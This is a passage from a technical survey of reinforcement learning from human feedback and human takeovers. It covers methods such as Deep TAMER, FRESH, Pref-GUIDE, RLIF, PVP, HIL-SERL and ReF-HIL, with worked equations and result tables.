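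I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same. About 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study fitted a single habit throughout, but some teachers changed theirs on purpose. One participant let mistakes pass while the dog was new to the task and punished them later, so the meaning of silence after a mistake changed.

The model also has no separate case for a teacher who stops paying attention. Suppose the teacher from the worked example praises a move once and then leaves the room. The praise multiplies the odds that the move is correct by 19, but each later silence divides them by about 6, so two silences more than cancel the praise. An agent would need some other sign that the teacher is still watching to safely treat silence as evidence.

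### Marking recorded battles

Live feedback is impractical when events move too fast for a person to follow. In 2010, Judah, Roy and colleagues let people judge recordings instead (*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*). Their agent controlled five soldiers against five enemies in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. Between practice sessions, a user could replay a battle, pause it and mark any available action as good or bad, even one the agent had not taken.

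The agent does not learn action values. It has a policy with adjustable parameters θ, which make an action more or less likely depending on 27 features of the situation, such as the target's health. It looks for the parameters that maximise

J(θ) = λ × U(θ) − (1 − λ) × L(θ)

U is the policy's expected reward, estimated from recorded practice battles. The estimate gives more weight to battles that the new policy would be more likely to produce. L is the critique loss, which measures how far the policy disagrees with the user's marks. The agent learns only from practice when λ = 1 and only from the marks when λ = 0.

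The critique loss allows for several good actions. Judah and colleagues assume that the user considers some set of actions equally good, but marks only part of it. In their experiments, an action marked good is certainly in the set, an action marked bad is certainly not, and an unmarked one has a 50% chance. The probability that the agent picks an acceptable action in a given state is then

π(good) + ½ × π(unmarked) = ½ × [1 + π(good) − π(bad)]

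where π(good) is the total probability the policy gives to actions marked good, and likewise for the others. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, added up over the marked states. Suppose a soldier has ten possible actions, of which the user marks two as good and one as bad. A policy that chooses at random picks an acceptable action with probability ½ × (1 + 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.55. If the policy always takes one of the two good actions, the probability is 1, no matter how it divides its choices between them.

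No single value of λ suited all users, so the agent tried 11 values from 0 to 1. It found the best policy for each value, tested each policy in the game and kept the one that earned the most reward. This avoids setting the weight by hand but requires extra test battles.

Judah and colleagues measured the value of practice by giving the agent the recorded marks of four users, the best and worst on each of two maps. A positive score means the agent's side won, and the size of the score is the number of hit points the winners had left.

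| User | Number of marks | Marks alone | Marks and 100 practice battles | 100 practice battles alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, user 4 | 33 | 160 | 161 | −79 |
| Map 1, user 3 | 115 | −96 | 93 | −79 |
| Map 2, user 1 | 36 | 21 | 88 | −34 |
| Map 2, user 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 | −34 |

After 500 practice battles without marks, the agent scored only −7 on the first map and 12 on the second. It did much better with both marks and practice, and practice made up for the poor start it got from user 3's marks. The number of marks was a poor guide to their value, since user 4 achieved far more with 33 marks than user 3 did with 115.

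The results were less clear when ten people trained agents live. Each person trained one agent with marks alone for 30 minutes and another with marks and practice for 60 minutes. Everyone's marks-only agent beat pure practice, but fewer people reached high scores with the agent that combined marks and practice.

| Score reached | Marks alone | Marks and practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
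| 50 or more | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 80 or more | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 or more | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The users had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice session to finish. Most gave nearly twice as many marks to the system without practice, where they could see the effect of their marks almost at once. After some practice sessions the agent played badly and appeared to have ignored earlier marks, which frustrated users. The choice of λ may have contributed, because a value close to 1 lets practice outweigh the marks. Judah and colleagues also think the practice sessions were too short, and suggest that in real use a person could leave and check on the agent later.

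### Making the agent respond at once

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed an agent to be less frustrating to teach. The teacher tells it which way to go, and it obeys immediately. If the teacher says "right", the agent keeps moving right for a set number of steps and remembers the advice for every state it passes through. It follows the same advice whenever it returns to those states, unless the teacher has replaced that advice. Elsewhere, the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning to choose its actions.

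Each of 24 people trained both the advice agent and a policy shaping agent, which used the same Bayesian Q-learning but learned from spoken praise and criticism. The task was to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. People found the advice agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent and quicker to respond. They spent less time training it, and it earned more reward on average. The number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26).

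The comparison does not isolate the effect of responding at once. Advice conveys more than a label, so the advice agent got more information from the same number of instructions. It also had to recognise only four words, whereas policy shaping relied on software trained on film reviews to classify remarks such as "That is a bad idea" as praise or criticism. Any mistakes in that classification would have lowered the effective consistency C.

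Obedience also prevents the agent's learned values from correcting a teacher's mistake, because the agent never tries another action in states with stored advice. Krening and Feigh accept this because they want people to decide how the agent performs a task. In one simulation, four instructions kept the agent away from the radiation. Its route took 12 steps and earned a reward of 100, while the shortest route took 10 steps and earned 102. The owner of the garden robot could use this method to keep it off the flowerbed permanently.

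Krening and Feigh's simulations also showed how an oracle can make a good design look bad. When advice lasted for five steps, the agent sometimes kept running into a wall. The oracle advised the agent in only 20% of steps, chosen at random, and often failed to correct this behaviour for many runs. A person would have noticed and spoken up. Krening and Feigh note that the simulated results might have led them to reject long-lasting advice if they hadn't considered this limitation.

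### Who decides when to give feedback

An agent can reduce the burden on a teacher by asking only about actions it is unsure of, as in the work of Erskine and colleagues, but people may respond differently when the agent asks for feedback than when they volunteer it.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 people in a virtual workshop. Participants sorted crates that a robot carried back and forth, and judged whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. One group opened the feedback window whenever they wanted. For the other group, it opened after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt.

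| | Participant decides | System asks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Responses per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive responses | 78% | 93% |

The regular questions produced more responses without clearly increasing reported mental workload or the time spent on each response. But the responses people volunteered matched how safe they said they felt in a questionnaire afterwards much better. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). A robot trained on the answers to the regular questions could therefore receive mostly praise even if the people around it felt unsafe.

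The timing and wording of the question may explain part of this result. The window appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers. A safety stop also prevented collisions, so people could consider the distance "sufficient" even if the robot had come uncomfortably close. The researchers excluded four other participants for giving no feedback, so the comparison leaves out the quietest teachers. They did not train a robot on the responses, and it remains open whether better timing would make up for having fewer labels.

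## How does feedback carry over to states nobody has judged?

Each person in the virtual workshop gave only a few responses, which could train a robot only if each response also applied to situations other than the one it referred to. Advise keeps a separate count for every state, which works in a small Pac-Man grid because the agent keeps returning to the same states. When an agent plays the Atari game Bowling from the screen, each state consists of two successive images of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers, and changing one pixel makes it a new state. Almost every state then has a net label count of 0, so the feedback has no effect there.

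The original TAMER could generalise because its designers described each state by a short list of useful numbers. A neural network can learn such a description from the images. It uses the same adjustable weights for every input, so correcting its prediction for one image also changes its predictions for similar images. This extends feedback to states nobody has judged, on the assumption that states the network treats as similar deserve similar feedback.

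### Deep TAMER

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a two-part network. The first part compresses the 51,200 numbers to 100. Before any teaching began, the researchers trained it on images from random play, together with a second network trained to rebuild each image from the 100 numbers. They then kept the first part's 76,035 weights fixed. The teacher's feedback trained only the second part, which has two layers of 16 units, one output per action and about 2,000 weights.

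After feedback f, the agent reduces this loss for every recent step:

loss = w × [H(s,a) − f]²

The weight w is the step's share of the credit, as in TAMER. But TAMER compares f with the weighted sum of the predictions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. Suppose two steps each have a weight of 0.5, their predictions are 2 and 0, and the feedback is +1. The weighted sum is already 1, so TAMER changes nothing, while Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards 1. Deep TAMER also stores all feedback and trains on a sample of it every ten steps, so it keeps learning between people's responses, which come only about once every 25 steps.

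Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Bowling. Beforehand, they had each played two games and practised teaching for ten minutes. They gave about 1,000 feedback signals per session. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. On average, the agents overtook the trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. The original TAMER, with its linear model, learned nothing useful from the images. Reinforcement learning algorithms of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270, even after days of training.

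Bowling suits this kind of teaching because each throw involves only a few decisions and the teacher sees the result within seconds. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the decisive move, so the researchers spread the credit evenly over delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. A distribution that favoured shorter delays gave worse results. Deep TAMER ignores the task reward, so the agent has nothing further to learn from once the teacher leaves.

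### Adding a Q-network

A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Watkins and Dayan's proof does not cover DQN because the network has no separate entry for each state and action.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained a DQN and a Deep TAMER network side by side. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s,a) + α_h H(s,a)

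This is action biasing with two networks. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

The tests used an 8-by-8 maze and a small taxi game. A simulated teacher gave positive feedback for each step that brought the agent closer to its target and negative feedback for the others. The feedback arrived zero, one or two steps late with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, but the agent assumed all three delays were equally likely. The researchers also varied how often the teacher responded, and in some tests the teacher stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes.

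Adding the feedback directly to a DQN's reward helped only when the feedback arrived without delay. Deep TAMER performed particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once the teacher left. DQN-TAMER performed best with rare feedback and kept improving from the task reward after the teacher left. In a demonstration, a robot car learned to navigate a physical maze from a person's facial expressions, even though the software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time.

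*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, questions whether a teacher that measures distance represents real people, who tend to give more praise and change their standards. Such a teacher also makes the same mistake whenever a wall forces the agent into a detour, because the first steps lead away from the goal.

The maze is a weak test of generalisation, since a table could easily hold an entry for each of its 64 squares. In a harder version, the agent could see only the eight squares around it. Many places then look identical even though the goal lies in different directions, so moving north may earn praise in one place and scolding in another. The network has to make the same prediction for both because its input is the same. In this version, DQN-TAMER still did better than the other methods when feedback stopped.

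### Estimating whether an action is best

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, adapted Advise to networks. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, has one output per action: y, the probability that this action is best in the given state. The designer supplies the consistency C, and the network learns the values of y that make the teacher's labels most likely:

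Pr("right") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

Pr("wrong") = y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C

The loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities. Suppose C is 0.8 and the network cannot distinguish ten similar states. Across these states, the teacher labels the same action "right" seven times and "wrong" three times. The loss is smallest when Pr("right") is 0.7, so y = (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 0.83. If all ten labels belonged to a single state, Advise would give 0.996. The network's estimate is lower because the action may be best in only some of the ten states.

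With 700 "right" labels out of 1,000, y would still be 0.83, so y does not indicate how much evidence it is based on. Wei and colleagues therefore train several networks with a shared base to estimate uncertainty better.

The agent multiplies these outputs by the DQN's Boltzmann policy. To limit the harm if the network overfits its labels, the method confines the outputs to a band around 0.5 that narrows over time. Once the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, feedback can change the ratio between two actions' probabilities by a factor of at most 1.5.

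In the experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target and received a reward only when it was very close. A trained DQN acted as the teacher, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of its labels. They averaged each method's results over 100 random parameter settings, because tuning with real people would be too expensive. The table shows the area under the learning curve compared with a DQN that had no teacher.

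| Share of correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Only the +16% and the −6% are statistically significant. Deep Policy Shaping received the true value of C each time, while DQN-TAMER had no comparable setting for the teacher's accuracy. Setting C correctly prevented significant harm from a poor teacher, but labels that were 60% correct still did not help the network.

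### Predicted feedback as reward

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) converts predicted feedback into extra reward for a DQN. A person watches recorded runs and marks actions and states as good or bad. The feedback network is built on the assumption that each state has one best action, and it outputs the probability p(a) that action a is the best one. Its loss is −ln p(a) if the person marked action a as good and −ln(1 − p(a)) if bad.

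A network makes a prediction for any picture, even an unfamiliar one. To detect unreliable predictions, FRESH uses ten output parts, or heads, for actions and ten for states. The heads share the network's lower layers, but each learns from a different random portion of the feedback. If the heads agree closely enough, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state the network rates as good.

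The published measure of agreement for actions depends on how the actions are numbered. It is the standard deviation of the action numbers the heads choose, with a limit of 1. If five heads choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the deviation is 0.53 and the agent accepts the prediction. If eight choose action 1 and two choose action 4, the deviation is 1.26 and the agent rejects the prediction, even though more heads agree. Counting the votes for each action would avoid this problem.

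People gave 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before the DQN began to learn, and added more after every 30 episodes. Over five runs, the agent averaged 187 in Bowling, 21% above a human expert and close to the roughly 180 that Xiao and colleagues cite for Deep TAMER. In Skiing, the agent matched the expert and did better than the feedback network acting alone, so the task reward added something the labels had not provided.

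In Bowling, the agent did almost as well with labels for actions alone but failed with labels for states alone. With a single head instead of ten, it scored below the human expert and varied more between runs. The extra reward could also create loops, as ordinary reward shaping can. To counter them, Xiao and colleagues penalized the agent whenever the screen hardly changed, and they suggested potential-based shaping as a future fix.

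### Generalising through descriptions

People often explain an action in words that fit many situations, such as "I'm dodging the car beside me". In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl trained a translation network to turn such sentences into a description of the agent's surroundings and the action taken. In a new state, the agent finds the training sentence that best fits its surroundings combined with any one action. The network then gives the probability of each action for that sentence, and the agent multiplies these probabilities by its own Boltzmann policy. The sentences' influence declines during training.

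The network learned from one Frogger map, and the agents then played on three new ones. Each description covered only the 3-by-3 area around the frog so that the network could not memorise the map. Trained programs supplied the actions, and a grammar produced the sentences describing them. The grammar used the correct rule 80% of the time in one set of examples and 60% in the other, and each set had about 1,400 to 1,500 examples. On all three maps, agents with either set learned faster than agents using ordinary Q-learning or policy shaping based on the recorded actions alone. On two maps, the less accurate set worked better. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the errors kept the network from fitting its examples too closely.

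It is unclear how much of the gain came from language. None of the comparison agents used a network trained on the same surroundings and actions but without sentences, and such a network might have generalised just as well.

In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) moved to human-written sentences and pixel images of Frogger states. One network, trained on 1,741 examples, generates advice for the current image, and another uses the image and the advice to score the actions. The agent mixes these scores with those of its own policy, and the weight on advice falls to zero after about 6,000 of 10,500 episodes. When the only rewards were +400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, the agent without advice learned to avoid dying by doing nothing. The advised agent learned to reach the goal and kept doing so after the advice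 ended.

### Ratings that change over time

Recent work has tested generalisation with many more people. In GUIDE, a method from 2024, a person rates the agent continuously between −1 and 1, and the agent adds the ratings to a task reward that comes only at the end. A network learns to predict the ratings and supplies them after the person leaves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined ratings from 50 people on three visual tasks. Each person rated five minutes of bowling, ten minutes of searching for treasure and ten minutes of hide-and-seek.

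Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments. This was clearer in the two longer tasks than in bowling. They think that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to pursue the goal. Part of the inconsistency may also come from the network's input. Each rated clip contains only three successive images, so it cannot show whether the agent is entering a corner for the first time or the fifth.

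Suppose a person first rates standing still at 0.2 and exploring at 0.6. Later, with higher standards, they rate exploring at −0.2 three times and walking to the treasure at 0.5. The average rating for exploring is now 0, so a network that predicts averages would score standing still higher. Yet whenever the person judged two kinds of behaviour at about the same time, they ranked them correctly.

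Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within windows of ten, which cover five seconds and yield 45 pairs each. It treats a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, and a reward network learns to give the higher-rated moment in each pair the higher score. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way outperformed GUIDE on all three tasks. With feedback from all 50 people, they fell slightly below GUIDE on the treasure search.

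A second version trains one network per person, and all 50 networks vote on each pair. The share of votes becomes the label for a new reward network. This version gave the best results with both groups of people. On the two longer tasks, it beat both a detailed reward function written by experts and a single network trained on everyone's ratings, but it did not beat the single network on bowling. Voting uses feedback from 50 people, while GUIDE and the first version use one person's feedback for each agent, so the gain over them does not come from better use of the same amount of feedback.

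### Learning a direction of improvement

A label for one action says little about the others when an agent can choose among hundreds of directions. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, used relative corrections, such as "more to the left". Their network φ(s,a) learns to predict a small step in the direction the teacher indicated, and the agent applies it repeatedly:

new action = old action + φ(s, old action)

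For example, the agent might plan to walk at 10° when the right direction is 50°. If the network has learned to correct in steps of 20°, the plan changes to 30° and then to 50°, where the predicted correction is zero. The agent uses these corrected actions in every second episode, up to a cut-off, and a DQN learns from the resulting task reward.

Schiavi and colleagues tested this on billiards and on guiding a four-legged robot to a goal, mostly with simulated teachers. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training steps needed by about a third. It took five times as many right-or-wrong labels to get the same reduction. In navigation, the DQN alone was ineffective, but 350 to 500 corrections were enough to guide it. So were 50 to 100 demonstrations, probably because walking straight towards the goal works well there. Right-or-wrong labels were again less efficient, and almost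 ten times as many were needed as corrections.

For a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in less than 40 minutes, choosing between "already right", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They trained the policy in simulation, and a real robot then used it to cross several obstacle courses with few collisions.

### When similar states need different feedback

The six-square grid shows how a feedback model can be wrong even if the teacher is correct. Moving down is wrong in the top-left and top-middle squares but correct in the top-right square, where it leads to the goal. Suppose the model fits a straight line across the three columns, with "wrong" as −1 and "correct" as +1.

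| Labels for moving down | Top-left | Top-middle, above the pit | Top-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct label in each outer square | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1,000 labels in each outer square, 80% correct | about −0.6 | about 0 | about +0.6 |
| One correct label in each of the three squares | −1.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

More labels in the outer squares average out the teacher's random mistakes, but the prediction above the pit stays near 0. A label in the middle square helps, though a straight line still cannot match all three labels. A neural network can fit all three, but its predictions in states without labels depend on its design and training, and it may make the same error throughout a region.

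Agreement between several models does not reliably expose this kind of error. Ten straight lines, each fitted to a different selection of correct labels from the two outer squares, would all predict exactly 0 above the pit, and a test like the one in FRESH would treat this agreement as complete confidence. The consistency C does not capture the error either, because it describes the teacher. A designer could measure the network's accuracy by comparing its predictions with labels held back from some states, but this reveals errors only in the kinds of states that people have judged.

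In CueLearner, Schiavi and colleagues tried to adapt a trained navigation policy to a building with narrow corridors and doorways, using a feedback network. They also let a route planner, the simulated teacher for this task, correct the robot directly.

| Corrections to the policy | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4% |
| Feedback network, up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Feedback network, up to 180° | 61% | 21% |
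| Route planner, up to 180° | 93% | 3% |

The planner could supply the large corrections the robot needed, but the network had not learned them well enough. The network did better with a small change that affected every state in the same way. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, the success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%.

New labels help most in the states the agent now reaches. FRESH collects them as the DQN improves, and when CueLearner adapts a finished policy, it collects feedback on the corrected actions as well as the original ones. If the teacher has left, the agent depends on the task reward to overcome errors in the predicted feedback. DQN-TAMER and Deep Policy Shaping make this easier by reducing the influence of feedback over time. GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE instead keep using the predicted feedback as reward, so a persistent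 error can change which behaviour receives the most reward.

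## What can an agent learn when a person takes over the controls?

A rating comes after the agent has acted, which is too late to keep a car out of a ditch or stop a robot arm from cracking a circuit board. In such tasks, a person usually watches the agent, takes over when something goes wrong, and hands control back afterwards. Each intervention implicitly labels the agent's action as bad enough to stop and the person's action as better.

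The simplest way to use an intervention is to copy it. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions, but small errors lead the agent into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, adds the person's corrections to the recordings, which reduces this problem because the corrections begin in situations the agent has reached. Copying still limits the agent to the quality of the person's actions. A driver who brakes hard just before a collision teaches the car to brake hard, when keeping its distance would be better. Other methods therefore use the intervention to train a critic, so that the agent can learn to act better than the person who corrected it.

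### A takeover as a negative reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, uses no task reward. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. For a step from s to s′, the critic's target is

−1 + γQ(s′,a′) if the person takes over in s′, and γQ(s′,a′) otherwise

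where a′ is the action the agent's policy would choose in s′. An action's value is therefore minus the discounted number of takeovers the agent can expect after it. The person's own steps also become training data, but with a reward of 0, so the agent has no particular reason to copy them.

This works only if the timing of takeovers is informative. In simulations, Luo and colleagues used an "expert" policy to supply the corrections and a separate value function to determine when the expert stepped in. If the expert's action had a clearly higher value than the agent's, the expert took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise about 5%. The tasks were turning a pen in a robot hand and moving a walker or hopper forward. The pen scores are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other two tasks matches a reference expert.

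| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a poor expert, RLIF far outperformed both the expert and HG-DAgger. However, the walker's judge was excellent even when the expert was poor. Pairing the 20% expert with weaker judges lowered the score from 103 to 67 and then to 34. Random takeovers worked surprisingly well with good experts, probably because the −1 falls mostly on the agent's steps, which makes the expert's actions look better by comparison.

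Luo and colleagues also proved that RLIF's shortfall from the best policy is at most

min(judge's shortfall, expert's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the drop in value that triggers a takeover, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert or the judge. The corresponding bound for copying contains only the expert's shortfall. The proof assumes a stricter supervisor than the simulations do. This supervisor also steps in when the agent falls short of the judge's preferred action. A driver who takes over only when she could do better herself gives no further signal once the car drives as well as she does.

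A robot arm supervised by a real person learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After about 20 minutes of training, including resets and computation, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

### High values for the person, low values for the agent

RLIF does not record which action the person overruled. Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method of Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, uses both labels directly. For every step under human control, it stores the person's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent would have taken. The critic then minimises the sum of two losses:

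label loss = [Q(s,a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s,a_n) + 1]²

temporal-difference loss = [Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,b)]²

The first applies only to steps the human controls, while the second applies to all executed steps. Because the second contains no reward, it only spreads the values of +1 and −1 to earlier situations.

The critic cannot compute a target for the overruled action, because that action was never carried out and nobody knows which state would have followed. This rules out the seemingly simpler method of giving the person's action a reward of +1 and the overruled action −1. Rewarding only the person's actions is worse. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful, because it could collect +1 at every step by driving so badly that the person never let go of the wheel.

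A small example shows how RLIF and PVP differ. A car can be in the middle of its lane or at the edge. The agent steers left from the middle and reaches the edge, where it is about to steer left again, into the ditch. The driver takes over and steers right, back to the middle. The discount is 0.9 and all values start at 0.

| Action | Target in RLIF | Target in PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, left (the agent's last step) | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
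| Edge, left (overruled) | None | −1 |
| Edge, right (the driver's step) | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | +1 from the label loss, 0 from the other |

RLIF teaches the car to stay away from the edge. If the action values are stored in a table, it would teach nothing about what to do at the edge, since both actions there keep a value of 0. With a neural network, the penalty for steering left elsewhere may also lower the value of steering left at the edge.

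PVP teaches the car to recover from the edge, but it can also teach the car to steer toward it. If the two losses have equal weight, the value of steering right from the edge settles at 0.84. Steering left from the middle leads to the edge, so its value is 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 0.76, whereas the value of driving straight on is 0.9 × 0.76 ≈ 0.68. The car would therefore weave to the edge and back. To prevent this, the driver also has to overrule the first move to the left. Peng and colleagues encouraged their participants to step in whenever the car did something they would not do themselves, which may explain why their agents steered smoothly.

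### Driving with little human data

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Peng and colleagues had people supervise a car in heavy traffic and then tested it alone on new roads. IWR and HACO are earlier methods for learning from takeovers, and SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that used the simulator's task reward.

| Method | Steps under human control | All training steps | Success |
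|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | – | 7.3% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 85.7% |
| PVP without the temporal-difference loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| PVP with task reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 75.5% |

PVP matched SAC with a twenty-fifth of the training steps. The cars crashed about 77 times during training with PVP and 2,760 times with SAC. Success dropped to 22% when PVP did not spread the labels to other situations. The comparison with other takeover methods is less certain, because the researchers ran those methods fewer times and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

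In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP reached 73% success within about 30 minutes, compared with 60% for IWR. Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so PVP draws half the steps in each training batch from human-controlled driving. Without this balance, success fell to 33%. The agent also acts without random exploration. A version that explored randomly reached only 20%, and its human supervisors complained that the car swerved too unpredictably for them to react.

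### Corrections as ordinary experience

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the takeover no label at all. In their system, HIL-SERL, a robot learns from a task reward. An image classifier, trained beforehand on successes and failures, gives a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The critic's loss is the usual one:

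[Q(s,a) − (r + γQ(s′,a′))]², with a′ chosen by the agent's policy

The person influences learning through the experience the critic trains on. One store holds 20 to 30 demonstrations and all later corrections. A second holds all experience from training, including the same corrections. Each batch takes half its steps from each store. If the first contains 1,000 steps and the second 10,000, the critic trains on a corrected step 11 times as often as on one of the robot's own.

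The researchers compared HIL-SERL with behavioural cloning on the same amount of human data. Some of the results were:

| Task | Training time | Cloning | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
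| Mount a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

On average the trained robots also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds against 9.6 for cloning. The task reward makes this possible because discounting favours quicker success, and the critic can learn that some of the person's movements were unnecessary. But the task reward also overrides the owner's interventions when the two conflict, so the garden robot would still return to the flowerbed. RLIF and PVP avoid this because they have no task reward.

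### Actions the critic overrates because nobody tried them

A neural network critic assigns a value to every action, including those the agent has never taken. Some of these estimates are too high, and a policy that maximizes estimated value will select those actions. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the critic independently rates each one +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest rating will be +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The temporal-difference target then carries this error into the estimated values of earlier actions that lead to the same state.

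An agent that explores alone eventually tries an action it overrates and learns from the result, but a supervisor can prevent this. In HIL-SERL, if the critic overrates steering left at the edge and the driver takes over each time the car is about to do it, the critic is never trained on the result. Correcting the estimate then depends on the network's generalisation from other experience. PVP avoids this error by setting the overruled action's target to −1, and RLIF does so by penalising the step before the takeover. HIL-SERL reports that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. It also warns against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because they inflate the critic's values early in training.

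Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, saw the effect on real robots, which kept returning to bad positions even after repeated corrections. They attribute this partly to the difference between human and robot actions and to the many training updates per new piece of data. Their critic predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action and discards the highest predictions when it computes targets. During training, the robot samples several actions and takes the one whose worst predicted returns have the highest average. Like RLIF, GAINS gives a reward of −1 before a takeover, but it also gives +10 for success. Its reported success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

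### Staying near human actions

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, proposed two further restraints on the critic. The first anchors it to successful human experience. A separate critic learns from demonstrations and from takeovers that ended in success, along with some recorded failures. It supplies a reference action a_ref for each state and an estimate I(s) of that action's value. The main critic splits its own estimate into the value of the reference action, B(s), and the difference D(s,a) between any other action and the reference. Leaving aside that the method keeps separate values for several time horizons, the added losses are

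floor loss = [max(0, I(s) − B(s))]²

ranking loss = max(0, c + D(s,a))

where c is the cost of one time step. The floor loss acts only if the main critic rates the reference action below I(s). If I is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the loss is 0.09, but if B rises to 0.9, it is 0. The ranking loss applies to as many as ten of the robot's actions just before a takeover and pushes their values at least c below the reference. This corrects the overruled behaviour without lowering the value of good actions in the same state.

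The second restraint is a "fence" around human actions. A network learns a score that is high near actions people have taken in similar states. An action lies inside the fence if its score is at least 90% of the reference action's score. Inside, the agent may choose whatever action the critic rates highest, with no penalty for departing from the person's example. Outside, the method replaces the critic's estimate with

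B(s) − c − (distance from a_ref)²

so an untried action far from human behaviour can never look better than the reference, whatever the network would have guessed.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, each method started from 20 demonstrations. The table gives success over 60 test trials.

| Task | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
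| Unscrew a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 0% | 5% | 91.7% |
| Route two cable branches | 0% | 5% | 95% |

ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90% success. HIL-SERL's near-total failure is hard to reconcile with its original paper, which reported 100% success on a similar plug task after 2.5 hours of training. A shorter run and the adaptation to a different robot could each explain part of the difference.

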